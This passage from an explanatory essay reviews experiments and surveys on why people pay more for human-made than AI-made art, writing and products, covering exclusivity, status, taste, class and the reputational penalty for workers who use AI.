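Two more studies avoided this problem by using one product for two purposes. Participants imagined they were doctors choosing between two posters of a skull, either to decorate their office or to explain anatomy to patients. The researchers told them that a human had made one poster and a machine the other, and swapped the labels for half the participants. In the first study, with 322 people, the machine was an algorithm that had designed the picture, and both posters were printed on a printing press. In the second, with 402 people, the machine was a drawing robot. The table shows how likely people were to buy the poster on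 the right, on a scale from 1 (definitely the left) to 7 (definitely the right).

| | Human credited with right poster | Machine credited with right poster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, to decorate | 4.39 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
| Algorithm, to teach | 4.30 | 3.25 | 1.05 |
| Robot, to decorate | 4.79 | 2.47 | 2.32 |
| Robot, to teach | 3.84 | 2.83 | 1.01 |

The label mattered about twice as much for decoration as for teaching. In the first study, nobody made either poster by hand, so contact with the maker can't explain the preference.

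Granulo and colleagues also concluded from the first study that consumers dislike machine production for symbolic products. The score for an algorithm-designed poster fell from 3.25 when the poster was for teaching to 2.31 when it was for decoration, while the score for a human-designed one barely changed. But every participant was choosing between one poster of each kind, so when the algorithm's poster was on the right, a low score could equally mean that people were drawn to the human's poster on the left. In the robot study, most of the change was instead in the scores for the human's poster. These studies therefore show that purpose matters, but they can't distinguish a preference for human work from a dislike of machine work.

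In the robot study, the extra preference for human work in decoration appeared among people with a high need for uniqueness but not among those with a low need. To investigate further, the researchers asked 201 people about glasses, since wearers express themselves more through frames than through lenses. On a six-point scale, people preferred human-made frames (4.47) but had no clear preference about lenses (3.69). This pattern is weaker than the one Knowledge at Wharton described, in which people preferred machine-made lenses.

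People also wanted their frames to be more original and uncommon than their lenses. In a statistical model of several competing explanations, this desire for uniqueness accounted for 0.22 points of the 0.78-point gap between frames and lenses, and love accounted for only 0.01. The estimate for quality was 0.04, but its margin of error reached 0.26, so quality might matter as much as uniqueness.

This counts against contained love as a universal explanation, though people may think of love when choosing a present for a parent but not when choosing glasses. It's less helpful for judging status, because a person who wants unusual frames may want to look superior or just different. The poster studies don't remove the audience either, because patients would see the poster whichever purpose it served. All the purchases were also imaginary, so nobody had to spend money to be different.

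### Luxury goods and an audience

People often buy luxury goods for others to see, so these goods are an obvious place to look for status motives. *Technology devalues luxury?* argues that using technology to design luxury products lowers their emotional value but raises their functional value. If so, AI design should hurt a fashion house more than it hurts a luxury brand whose customers mainly want performance.

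*Generative AI Design Devalues Luxury?* reports three online experiments on AI-designed luxury products. Participants saw these products as more technologically sophisticated but less artistic, and valued them less because artistry mattered more. The loss was smaller when a human and an AI had designed the product together, or when participants read about the AI's ability to make art. The second result is hard to explain if people simply want proof of expensive human labour, because reading about the AI's ability adds no labour to the product. It makes more sense if buyers doubt that an AI can produce something artistic.

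Demand for a luxury fashion collection falls when it is labeled as designed by customers rather than by the company. Shoppers expect lower quality and think the collection fails to signal high status. Demand falls less for products that people don't use to signal status. This is better evidence that buyers want to display status than a simple human-versus-AI comparison, because both collections have human designers and only the designers' prestige differs. It also suggests that being human-made is not enough to give a luxury product status. Like a customer-designed handbag, an AI-designed one might lose value because its designer has no prestige.

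A study of credit cards is a good model for testing whether being seen by others affects what people buy. In 2018 Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues described an experiment in which an Indonesian bank offered some customers a platinum card and others the same benefits without the platinum name. More people wanted the platinum card, and because the benefits were the same, the extra demand must have come from the name. Transaction data also showed that platinum cardholders were more likely to use their cards in social settings.

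A researcher could print the author line on the side of some haiku mugs and under the base of others. All buyers would know who wrote the haiku, but their colleagues would see the line only if it was on the side. If the premium were larger for those mugs, display would be a good explanation. Neither Conlon and Schwardmann's game market nor Abel and Johnson's experiment with the unfinished story had a comparable audience, so their failure to find a premium can't rule out display.

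### Wanting what others can't have

An audience is unnecessary if people enjoy having something that others lack. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, express this idea in a simple model:

value of owning it = own enjoyment + α × (enjoyment of the keenest person who must go without − own enjoyment)

The second part counts only if that person would enjoy the object more than the owner does, and α measures how strongly the owner cares about the difference. Suppose a mug gives its owner £6 of enjoyment, α is 0.5, and a stranger who can't buy one would get £9 of enjoyment from it. The mug is then worth £6 + 0.5 × £3 = £7.50 to its owner. If the stranger could buy one too, or would get only £5 of enjoyment from it, the mug would be worth £6 to its owner.

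In their first experiment, 118 people came to a lab in groups of four, six or eight and could buy a T-shirt designed for the lab's experiments. They stated the most they would pay, and a random draw set the price for buyers, as in the mug example earlier. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar between one and three people from buying. The median price that the remaining people would pay for the same shirt was $5, compared with $2.50 in sessions where everyone could buy.

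This experiment is the source of the claim that exclusion doubles willingness to pay. Imas's essay mentions the doubling together with the buyers' anonymity, but people in this experiment sat in the same room and saw who had lost the chance to buy, so some may have wanted to look like lucky insiders. The average, which depends less than the median on where the middle person falls, rose by $1.69, or nearly 50%.

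A second experiment, with 274 people, auctioned one shirt to each group. Buyers might take a limited supply as a sign of quality, but here the supply was the same for every group. When two of the six people in a group were randomly excluded from bidding, the remaining four offered nearly 60% more on average than bidders in groups of six with nobody excluded. Normally, bidders should offer less when they have fewer rivals.

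The model predicts that the effect of exclusion depends on who is excluded, and that barring uninterested people shouldn't add to an item's appeal. In another version of the auction, the experimenter asked people how much they wanted the shirt and then barred those who wanted it least. Bids were generally closer to those in ordinary auctions. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the difference between the two kinds of exclusion was clear only in groups of six.

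Imas and Madarász then ran experiments online, where participants were anonymous, and sold prints of a painting by one of them. In the third experiment, each of 446 buyers named three prices for a print, depending on whether the computer would toss a coin for one, two or three other people. Each of those people would lose the chance to buy if their coin landed on heads. One in ten buyers had a decision carried out.

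| Coins tossed | Change in price if the others want the print at least as much | Change in price if the others want it no more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | starting price of $3.67 | starting price of $3.33 |
| 2 | +32 cents | −13 cents |
| 3 | +68 cents | −9 cents |

The small falls in the last column could easily be random variation. The contrast between the columns is the best evidence for the model, because buyers in both groups answered the same series of questions about coins. If they had only been guessing what the researchers wanted, or feeling lucky to keep their own chance, their prices should have risen in both groups.

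When the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, 51% of buyers offered more as the number of coins rose, 29% offered the same and 20% offered less. But 26% also offered more when the others were no keener than the buyer, which the model doesn't predict. So the wish to have what others want may explain the behaviour of only about a quarter of buyers.

In the fourth experiment, 100 people each gave two prices for the print, one if all of them could buy it and one if a lottery would let only 60 of them buy it. The median price was $4 without the lottery and $6 with it. Imas and Madarász calculate that a seller would have made more profit by turning away 40 people at random, as long as each print cost at least $2 to supply. This might help explain why some shops and restaurants put up with long queues instead of raising their prices.

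The anonymous experiments are evidence against display as a motive, because a status signal needs someone to receive it. Nobody could see who had bought a print, yet 53% of buyers in the fourth experiment still offered more when others would go without. This is consistent with a wish to have what others lack, because the buyer knows about the exclusion even if nobody else does. Imas and Madarász illustrate the difference with diamonds. Someone who only wants to impress other people can save money by buying a convincing fake, but someone who enjoys having what others can't afford needs a real diamond, because hardly anyone longs for a fake one.

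The buyers were anonymous during the sale, but they could still hang the print at home and tell visitors how hard it was to get. Impressing visitors seems an unlikely reason to pay an extra $2 for an unknown artist's work. A stricter version of the experiment would sell something people use up alone, such as a bar of chocolate.

Whether this private pleasure counts as a status motive depends partly on how status is defined. In Chicago Booth Review, Imas says that knowing other people are worse off can make people feel good about their own status. On that view, the buyers were enjoying a higher rank, but they weren't showing off, because only they knew about it.

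### Scarce prints and plentiful games

The T-shirt and print experiments didn't compare human work with machine work, so on their own they can't explain why people pay more for human-made goods. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes newer work with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for physical art prints that were described as involving different amounts of AI. Human-made prints gained 44% in value when there was one copy instead of many, and AI-generated prints gained 21%. Imas concludes that AI involvement makes a work feel easy to reproduce, even if the seller promises to make few copies.

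Suppose a human print and an AI print would each fetch £10 if there were many copies:

| | Many copies | One copy |
|---|---|---|
| Human print | £10.00 | £14.40 |
| AI print | £10.00 | £12.10 |
| Human-made premium | £0 | £2.30 |

The same buyers would pay no premium for a human-made print when there are many copies, but a £2.30 premium when there is only one. The premium depends on the starting prices as well as the percentages. If people preferred the AI's picture and would pay £12 for it when there are many copies, they would pay £14.52 for a single copy, slightly more than for the human one.

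Imas and Madarász's model can explain why exclusivity adds less value to the AI print. In the model, excluding people creates no extra value if they can get a perfect substitute elsewhere at the same price or less. Someone who misses out on the only copy of an AI picture might expect to be able to generate a very similar one. In that case, buyers are paying for credible scarcity, which a human artist happens to provide, rather than for human labour as such. An AI company might be able to compete by proving that nobody could generate the picture again.

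Other explanations could account for the 44% and 21%. Buyers may think a single copy received more of a human artist's attention, or is more likely to rise in value if the artist becomes famous. They may also expect it to be better, since an artist might save the best work for a single print. To exclude these explanations, researchers could sell human and AI prints in editions of the same size and use a lottery to decide how many people may buy. Unlike the number of copies, the lottery would not affect beliefs about quality.

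A lack of exclusivity could also explain why Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear premium for human-designed games. One customer's turn at a game didn't stop anyone else from playing, so exclusivity couldn't raise the price of either kind of game. If the premium comes from exclusivity, even people with exactly the same tastes should pay it for a one-off print but not for these games.

This is only a possible explanation, since games and prints differ in many other ways. For example, people may care who made a picture on their wall but not who designed a falling-block game. Researchers could test this explanation by selling the games again and promising some buyers that nobody else will ever be able to play their copy or anything like it. If a premium for human designers appeared only among those buyers, exclusivity would be the likely cause. If it didn't, the difference between the two markets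 would need another explanation, such as that the games give buyers no object to keep.

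## Testing whether dislike of machine-made work follows taste or class

Buyers who disliked machine-made work only because they were raised to find it vulgar would not care whether the human-made version was exclusive or whether anyone saw them with it. Showing that such buyers exist takes two kinds of evidence. A blind comparison can show whether people dislike how machine-made work looks, reads or sounds, but only data about those people can show whether the ones who dislike it tend to have more education or a higher social class.

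Dislike of machine-made work can follow either taste or class without following the other. If everyone found a haiku written by AI clumsy, disliking it would not be a sign of anyone's class. If graduates enjoyed the haiku as much as everyone else until they learned that a machine wrote it, their dislike might be a sign of their class but would have nothing to do with how the poem reads.

### Blind comparisons

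Some blind tests use so few works that the choice of works can decide the result. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025), people rated four paintings, two by AI and two by human artists. The average ratings were almost equal, at 3.3 out of 5 for AI and 3.2 for humans. But the AI painting scored higher in the first pair (3.9 to 2.7) and lower in the second (3.0 to 3.4), so a researcher who used only one pair could have reported a clear preference for AI or human work, depending on the pair.

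In late 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten ran a much larger test, in which it showed readers 50 pictures and asked which ones a human had made. More than 11,000 people took part. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, and six of the ten most popular pictures were made by AI. The organiser had left out AI pictures with obvious defects, such as malformed hands. The test therefore showed how people respond to the best AI pictures of 2024, which may differ from how they respond to the ones they usually see.

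These tests treated viewers as a single group. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared readers trained in creative writing with general readers. Writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American qualification in creative writing, and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which. In a second round, an AI model had received extra training on the complete works of the author it was imitating.

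| Share of choices that favoured the AI | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Ordinary AI, likeness to the author | 29% | 51% |
| Specially trained AI, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Specially trained AI, likeness to the author | 74% | 80% |

(The figures for ordinary AI follow from the paper's odds ratios.)

The first row is the best evidence that some people dislike how AI writing reads, and that this dislike is related to training. The MFA-trained readers also agreed with each other about writing quality far more than the general readers did, scoring 0.41 compared with 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trained readers seem to have shared a standard, much like the learned codes in Bourdieu's theory of taste.

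But hiding the source doesn't stop readers from recognising it. Detection software flagged 97% of the ordinary AI passages, and the more machine-like it rated a passage, the less the MFA-trained readers liked it. They may have disliked the clichés, or guessed that a machine wrote the passage and marked it down for that. Measurable features of style, mainly clichés, accounted for only about 16% of the link between the software's ratings and the readers' dislike. The software flagged just 3% of the specially trained AI's passages, so the readers may have preferred these because they were better or because they couldn't tell that a machine wrote them.

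Either way, these readers did not reject all machine writing. The comparison also isn't between classes, because both groups had been to college. The MFA-trained readers were a small group who had written the human passages themselves, though nobody judged their own. The AI models date from 2024, and today's are much better.

### Loving a picture and believing that a person made it

*Beauty Is Human* reanalyses the 50-picture test, in which respondents judged who made each picture and then named a favourite. They thought a human had made their favourite 76.6% of the time, while other people thought so of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. The gap was 22 percentage points after adjusting for how human each picture looked in general and how readily each person answered "human". It was almost the same for AI-made and human-made favourites.

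The respondents also gave their opinion of AI art "on an artistic level". The table compares the two extremes.

| | Most negative about AI art | Most positive about AI art |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an AI picture as favourite | 47% | 60% |
| Of those, believed that a human made it | 80% | 56% |
| Pictures judged correctly | 63.9% | 60.3% |

AI had made 52% of the pictures, so people who loathed AI art would have picked an AI picture as their favourite about 52% of the time if they had chosen at random. They did so 47% of the time, so their dislike of AI art had little to do with how these particular pictures looked. The dislike could still be sincere, since they had probably formed it from ordinary AI pictures online, which nobody had screened for malformed hands.

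*Beauty Is Human* considers several reasons why people might credit their favourite pictures to humans. For example, they might enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they might take their enjoyment as a sign that a person made it. Some respondents' comments suggest the second explanation. When they explained a judgement with words such as "beauty" or "soul", they had answered "human" 80% of the time, compared with 22% for words such as "generic" or "soulless". Someone who calls a picture soulless may therefore be reporting a guess about its origin as much as a flaw in it.

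Because respondents named their favourite last, they might also have chosen it from among the pictures they had already credited to humans. An earlier poetry experiment, which the paper also reanalyses, avoids this problem. Its 230 participants rated ten poems, five by human poets and five by ChatGPT, and guessed who wrote each poem only after rating it. Each extra point on a seven-point scale made them 11.5 percentage points more likely to answer "human". Yet they rated the AI's poems higher, at 5.30 on average against 4.18 for the human poems, so judging authorship by enjoyment tended to mislead them. The human poets included Chaucer and Eliot, whose work is harder to enjoy on a quick reading.

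The paper has no results by education or income. The closest measure it reports is familiarity with art. People who called art their job or greatest passion correctly identified 66.9% of the pictures as human or AI, compared with 59.0% for those with almost no knowledge of art. But they were just as inclined to think that a human had made their favourite. The respondents were all readers of one blog who chose to take the test, so the general public might respond differently.

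### A Monet with a false label

In May 2026 an anonymous conceptual artist called SHL0MS posted part of a real Monet on X and claimed to have generated it with AI in Monet's style. The painting, of water lilies, dates from around 1915 and hangs in Munich. The post carried the site's "Made with AI" label and asked people to describe in detail what made the picture inferior to a real Monet. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting* that critics complained of muddled greens and a lack of coherent composition, and that one wrote more than 700 words on the picture's failings. Several critics later deleted their comments.

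Many people took the episode as proof that critics of AI art can't see what they claim to see, but it is weak evidence for that. One reason is that few people criticised the picture. *How an 'AI' Monet painting fooled 7M people* (Creative Bloq, 2026) makes clear that the 7 million figure counts views, and Semafor puts the number of people who replied with criticisms in the hundreds. If there were 700 of them, that would be one for every 10,000 views. People who thought the picture looked fine, or who recognised it, had little reason to answer a question about its faults.

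The wording of the question also prompted people to look for faults. Anyone can list faults in a real Monet if asked, and some of Monet's contemporaries did so unprompted. SHL0MS didn't ask the same question of a second group who believed the Monet was genuine, so nobody knows how much the false label added. De Rooij averaged experiments that assigned labels at random and found that the labels had a small effect on how people perceive a picture. The viral post shows only that a label can lead some people to find visual faults they probably wouldn't have found otherwise.

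Some experts weren't fooled. The painter Kendric Tonn defended the picture's depth and called it a credible Monet, though not one of the best. The art historian A. V. Marraccini identified it as a detail from a late Monet by comparing its brushstrokes with those of another painting. This is some evidence that trained viewers can notice things others miss, though journalists naturally quote the experts who got it right. Nobody recorded the critics' education or income, so the episode can't show whether class affected their reactions.

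### Who minds AI art

Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* nearly isolates the effect of a work's origin on how much people like it. In June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 American adults to imagine seeing a painting they really liked and later finding out that AI had made it. Because they already liked the painting, its looks can't explain a drop in their opinion of it. 49% said they would like it less, and 48% said their view would not change. For a song, the figures were 38% and 58%.

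Among adults under 30, 66% said they would like the painting less, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. This counts against the idea that the dislike will fade as people get used to AI, because young people use it more. In Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025), 72% of adults under 30 had used AI tools in the past month, compared with 48% of those 65 and over.

Pew's survey also found a racial gap, with 54% of White adults saying they would like the painting less, compared with 49% of Asian, 40% of Hispanic and 34% of Black adults. Age can't explain why White adults mind more, because White Americans are older on average than Black and Hispanic Americans, and older people mind less. Differences in education or wealth might explain it, but Pew's article doesn't break the answers down by either.

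Other surveys report results by income or education, but they cover attitudes to AI in general. In YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), 19% of Americans with family incomes under $50,000 expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 41% of those with $100,000 or more. Verasight found that 49% of people with a four-year degree were excited about what AI could bring to their lives, compared with 39% of those who had not studied beyond high school. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) notes that earlier surveys found no consistent pattern for either education or income.

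If disliking AI in general marked a high social class, these figures should show the opposite pattern. But they don't refute the narrower claim about culture, since a lawyer may welcome AI that summarises contracts and still object to a novel written by AI. Income is also a poor test of Bourdieu's theory, which is about cultural capital.

Surveys about culture show that dislike of AI work is common, but not who holds it. Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026) reports that 44% of American consumers were less interested in music made with AI and 24% were more interested. Net interest was −20, down from −13 in May 2025, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). Malay Mail (2025) reports that a Morning Consult poll of 2,244 American adults found divisions over AI music by age and politics. YouGov's *Artificial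 Intelligence* found that 45% of Americans thought AI was worse than people at writing novels and 20% thought it was better. For visual art, the figures were 35% and 28%. Some of the dislike may therefore come from a belief that AI work is bad, which people of any class can hold.

The data on occupation depend heavily on whom researchers recruit. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), 85% of respondents never used generative AI in their work. The researchers recruited them through flyers at a convention and through artists they trusted. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), for which creative professionals helped evaluate AI, only one of 50 reported using no AI and only four were negative about its future in creative work. Artists who hate AI were probably less likely to take part in the second study. A survey by the Strategic National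 Arts Alumni Project suggests that artists often use AI despite doubting its output. According to Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI*, 90% of the survey's respondents were sceptical of AI's output, but about half already used AI professionally.

Even a survey with the right questions could mislead if it reported only simple percentages. Verasight found that 74% of people with a degree had used AI in the past month, compared with 53% of people who had not gone beyond high school. Suppose that people who use AI mind AI paintings less, and that graduates mind them slightly more than other people with the same habits:

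| Would like an AI painting less | AI users | Non-users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 40% | 60% | 49% |
| Four-year degree | 44% | 64% | 49% |

Graduates mind machine-made work more than non-graduates in the first two columns, but the last column shows no difference by education. The difference disappears because graduates are more likely to use AI, and AI users mind less. Age and politics could hide a class difference in the same way, or create a false one. Adjusting for AI use can also mislead, since some people avoid AI because they dislike what it makes.

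Nobody appears to have published the data needed to settle this, which would come from a survey of attitudes to AI art, music or writing that also records education, income and cultural habits such as visiting museums, and controls for age, politics and AI use. Ideally, participants would also rate real works, some labelled and some not. If people with more cultural capital rated unlabelled AI works lower than others did, they would be responding to something in the works. If they gave the same ratings as everyone else until they saw the label, and then lowered them by more, that would be better evidence for the class account. If neither happened, that would be strong evidence against the class account.

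### The charge of gatekeeping

Without those data, some people infer a class motive from the critics' vocabulary. "Slop" is a common insult for AI work that people consider careless or worthless. In *Haute Slop*, Hromack finds much of the criticism in art and luxury fashion self-righteous and close to philistinism, and argues that dismissing generative AI outright rules out a whole medium, as critics once did with video and internet art. Advait Sarkar also accuses critics of class prejudice when they shame others for using AI at work.

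The strength of the charge of snobbery depends on what the critic objects to. Davis (2026), in *On AI Kitsch*, starts with a map that labels Ireland "AFRICA" and flowcharts whose parts don't connect. Anyone can see these faults, whatever their upbringing and whoever made the picture, so pointing them out isn't snobbish. Davis also exempts skilled work that people and machines make together from this criticism.

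But Davis then defines kitsch as bad art that people enjoy ironically or because it confirms a comforting view of the world, and argues that praising bad AI art helps make Silicon Valley look good. Here Davis is judging the people who like the pictures, which is much more open to the charge. Davis's main example is a set of robot-made oil paintings in gilt frames that hung in a business school where a university president was interviewing a bank executive. A doctoral student who mocks the taste of presidents and bankers fits Bourdieu's distinction between cultural and economic capital very well, though the paintings may still be as bad as Davis thinks.

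### The comparison with forgery

Critics of AI art can also accept that they might fail a blind test but deny that this matters. In 1937 the Vermeer expert Abraham Bredius declared a painting by the forger Han van Meegeren to be one of Vermeer's masterpieces. The painting looked the same after van Meegeren confessed in 1945, but hardly anyone thought the discovery was irrelevant to its value as art.

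Philosophers disagree about why. Alfred Lessing argued in 1965 that being a forgery is not in itself an aesthetic fault, because a work that was beautiful before the discovery is still beautiful afterwards. He said a forgery lacks originality, which is an achievement at a particular point in history. Denis Dutton replied in 1979 that achievement is part of what people appreciate in any work of art. For example, a listener who admires a pianist's speed has good reason to stop admiring it after learning that an engineer sped up the recording, even though it sounds the same.

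On Dutton's view, a reader who admired the haiku as a poet's feat of observation can reasonably admire it less after learning that nobody observed anything. This judgement doesn't require wealth, a degree or contempt for other readers. Dutton's view also explains a case Frank describes in a blog post about opposition to AI art. Fans of the Tedeschi Trucks Band bought all 885 copies of a concert poster, then were outraged by allegations that AI had made it. The band apologised and gave the profits to charity. The fans evidently liked how the poster looked but objected to how it was made.

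The comparison with forgery has limits, because a forger lies about who made the work and there is no such lie when a work is honestly labelled as AI-made. Critics can still make the weaker complaint that the work represents less of a human achievement, or a different one. But someone who chose the haiku from hundreds of attempts and revised it has also achieved something.

Critics who rely on this argument also have to give the work's origin as their reason. The argument doesn't help those who criticized the greens in the Monet, because they claimed to see a defect that did not depend on who painted it. Critics who do object to a work's origin have to apply that standard consistently. Hromack points out that art historians have long admired commercially produced multiples by artists such as Andy Warhol. Someone who values Warhol's prints but dismisses an artist's AI prints because they weren't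 made by hand needs a further reason. If they can't give one, it becomes more plausible that they are gatekeeping.

### AI art in elite institutions

Elite institutions sell and collect machine-made work, which is hard to reconcile with a simple class account in which the cultural elite rejects such work and everyone else accepts it. Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,500 in 2018, and the Museum of Modern Art in New York acquired an AI work by Refik Anadol in 2023. In *Media portrayal of AI-generated art as possessing or lacking cultural capital*, Samsonov (2024) studied press coverage of AI works that had sold at major auctions or won competitions. The articles presented the works as having every form of cultural capital that Bourdieu described, but gave equal space to people who disagreed.

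In January 2026, according to Hromack, the British Museum posted AI-generated images of women looking at its collection, then removed them within six hours after complaints. Gucci's creative director dismissed criticism of its AI images. Hermès hired an illustrator to make pictures with a handmade look. These were marketing decisions, so they are weaker evidence of elite taste than a museum acquisition. The complaints to the British Museum came from its social media followers, and nobody knows whether they were more or less educated than its curators.

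A defender of the class account could reply that the elite now distinguishes between kinds of AI art. Chan (2026), in *AI-Generated Art and the Bourdieusian Conundrum of Aesthetic Boundaries*, argues that AI tools complicate the traditional division between highbrow and lowbrow. People with high cultural capital might admire a named artist's installation in a museum and despise an anonymous AI picture on a restaurant wall. This would resemble the omnivores' selective taste in popular music, but the reply risks explaining any result after the fact. A researcher could test it by showing people the same AI pictures with either a museum's name or a restaurant's beside them. If the reply is right, the museum's name should raise ratings more among people with high cultural capital than among others with the same income.

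## Testing whether workers are protecting their standing

A poet who earns a living by writing haiku for mugs has much more to lose from AI than a customer who finds AI haiku vulgar. If the poet campaigns against AI, it could be to protect their income, the rank of their profession, or their own reputation for competence. The profession's rank falls if anybody can now do what used to take years of training, even if poets earn as much as before. The poet's own reputation may suffer if colleagues learn that an AI helped.

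As with buyers' motives, a researcher can tell these apart by removing one threat at a time.

| What the poet is protecting | Change that removes the threat |
|---|---|
| Income | The employer guarantees the poet's salary, whatever the AI can do |
| Rank of the profession | Only trained poets may use the AI |
| Personal reputation | Nobody can find out whether the poet used the AI |

Restricting the AI to trained poets also keeps out cheaper competitors, so it tests for concern about rank only if the poet's salary is already safe. The researcher must also show that untrained people get equally good haiku from the AI, because otherwise the poet may just be worried about bad haiku. A poet who still resists after all three changes has some other reason, such as a moral objection or an honest but mistaken belief that people do the job better. The game designers who overestimated what their games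 would sell for made a similar honest mistake.

### AI advice on blurred photographs

Reputation is the easiest of the three to test, because the researcher only has to change who can see what. Almog (2026) took this approach in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, with 450 US freelancers hired through Upwork. Each freelancer sorted 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as cats, chairs and trucks. After choosing a category, the worker saw an AI's answer and could switch to it. The workers knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

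The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would get a second job paying $20. Scores from a human-resources specialist helped decide who got it. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only how accurate they were. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew the specialist had been told to favour whoever was likely to be most accurate at the same task with the same AI, so they had no official reason to avoid using it.

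| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all photographs | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed with them | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who were more accurate than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Almog simulated what would have happened if the other workers had rejected a random 14% of the AI answers they had accepted. Their average gain from the AI would have fallen from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points that the visible group gained.

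The workers' fear of being penalized for using AI was realistic, at least if the specialist thought as they did. Almog asked 93 of the rehired workers to score the records of 20 others, and paid them partly according to how well a highly scored worker later performed. These evaluators had done the same job with the same AI while somebody watched how much they used it. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about 1 point, and an extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36 points.

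Almog's model shows how such a penalty changes a worker's best choice. When the AI disagrees, the worker should switch if

confidence in own answer < AI's accuracy − penalty for AI use

With no penalty, a worker should switch to the AI's answer when less than 85% sure of their own. With a penalty of 0.36, that threshold falls to 49%. A worker who is 60% sure that a blurred image shows a cat, when the AI's answer is a dog, should therefore switch in private but stick with the cat in public, even though switching would raise the chance of being right to 85%.

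The workers mainly seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. At the end, they could choose one kind of praise to appear on their public Upwork profile. Of those who expected the profile to mention how much they had used the AI, 25.8% chose praise for confidence in their own judgement, compared with 11.9% of those whose profile would not mention it. Praise for effort was the most popular choice in both groups. Almog also told half of the workers whose AI use would be visible that the specialist had been told they had good track records. This made no difference to how much they used the AI.

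The experiment is good evidence that concern for reputation reduces the use of AI, but not that workers oppose automation. The workers had applied for a job that included AI advice, and they usually took that advice when it contradicted them, even when the specialist could see that they had. Someone who objected to AI would have avoided it in private too. Almog also fixed the number of second jobs in advance, so workers had less reason to fear that using the AI would help it replace them. That makes the result about reputation clearer, but the experiment can't show how people behave when AI threatens their income.

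A good reputation could also earn workers money here by leading to the second job. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports a companion experiment without that incentive. In it, 220 people did a similar task and then joined a video call of a minute or two to learn whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on accuracy and luck. Half of them knew that the caller would also compare their AI use with the average. That half switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often than the others and were 2.7 points less accurate. So people will give up some accuracy to avoid looking dependent on AI in front of a stranger, even if the stranger's opinion has no effect on their pay.

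### What people hold against colleagues who use AI

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments on how people judge colleagues who use AI. An earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), summarises three studies. Employees expected others to see them as lazier and less competent if they got help from AI than if they got other help, and people did judge AI users that way. In a hiring task with real consequences, people who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users less often. The comparison with other help shows that the judges weren't objecting to help in general. Fuqua School of Business's *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* notes that AI users fared worse than people who asked a colleague or used other software.

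Either a status motive or a sensible guess about ability could produce this penalty. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed reviewers identical computer code and varied only the description of how an engineer had written it. The reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed that AI had helped. The lower rating could be reasonable even though the code was the same, because the reviewers were rating the engineer, and code written with AI's help is weaker evidence of the engineer's own ability.

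Suppose half of all engineers are skilled. Without AI, 90% of the skilled engineers and 30% of the others would produce code this good. With AI, 95% of the skilled engineers and 80% of the others would.

| | Chance that the engineer is skilled, given good code |
|---|---|
| Wrote it without AI | 90 ÷ (90 + 30) = 75% |
| Wrote it with AI | 95 ÷ (95 + 80) = 54% |

Even a reviewer with no status to protect should think less of the engineer who used AI, because good code is weaker evidence of skill when AI makes it easy to produce. That reasoning doesn't explain as easily why the penalty was larger for women and older engineers. The reviewers may have been more willing to believe that those engineers needed the help, which would be prejudice about sex and age rather than an attempt to protect the standing of programming.

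People may also resent others for using AI to avoid effort. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) paid people to count emojis in five pictures. Some could look up an AI's answer, which was always correct. A second group, of 491 people in the UK, could then destroy the £1 bonuses of counters who had perfect scores. Destroying 5p cost them 1p, and they gained nothing by it. On average, they destroyed 36% of the bonus when the counter had used the AI for every picture.

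Some of that destruction may have had nothing to do with AI, since people in similar games sometimes destroy money for no obvious reason. But they destroyed more as the counter's AI use rose, so the AI clearly mattered. They were probably punishing people for getting a reward without working for it. They had no profession to protect, since hardly anyone counts emojis for a living and the second group was a representative sample of the public. If people will pay to punish unearned rewards even when no profession is at stake, a penalty for AI use in a law firm isn't enough to show that lawyers are protecting their standing.

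The penalty may also change as AI use becomes normal. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that colleagues learn less from whether someone uses AI once it is standard practice, and that they also react to how well the person performs with it. If nearly every engineer uses AI, knowing that one of them did will barely change how skilled others think that engineer is. A penalty based on ability should then fade. A penalty based on the profession's rank might not, because AI would still have made the work easier for outsiders.

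### Hiding the help

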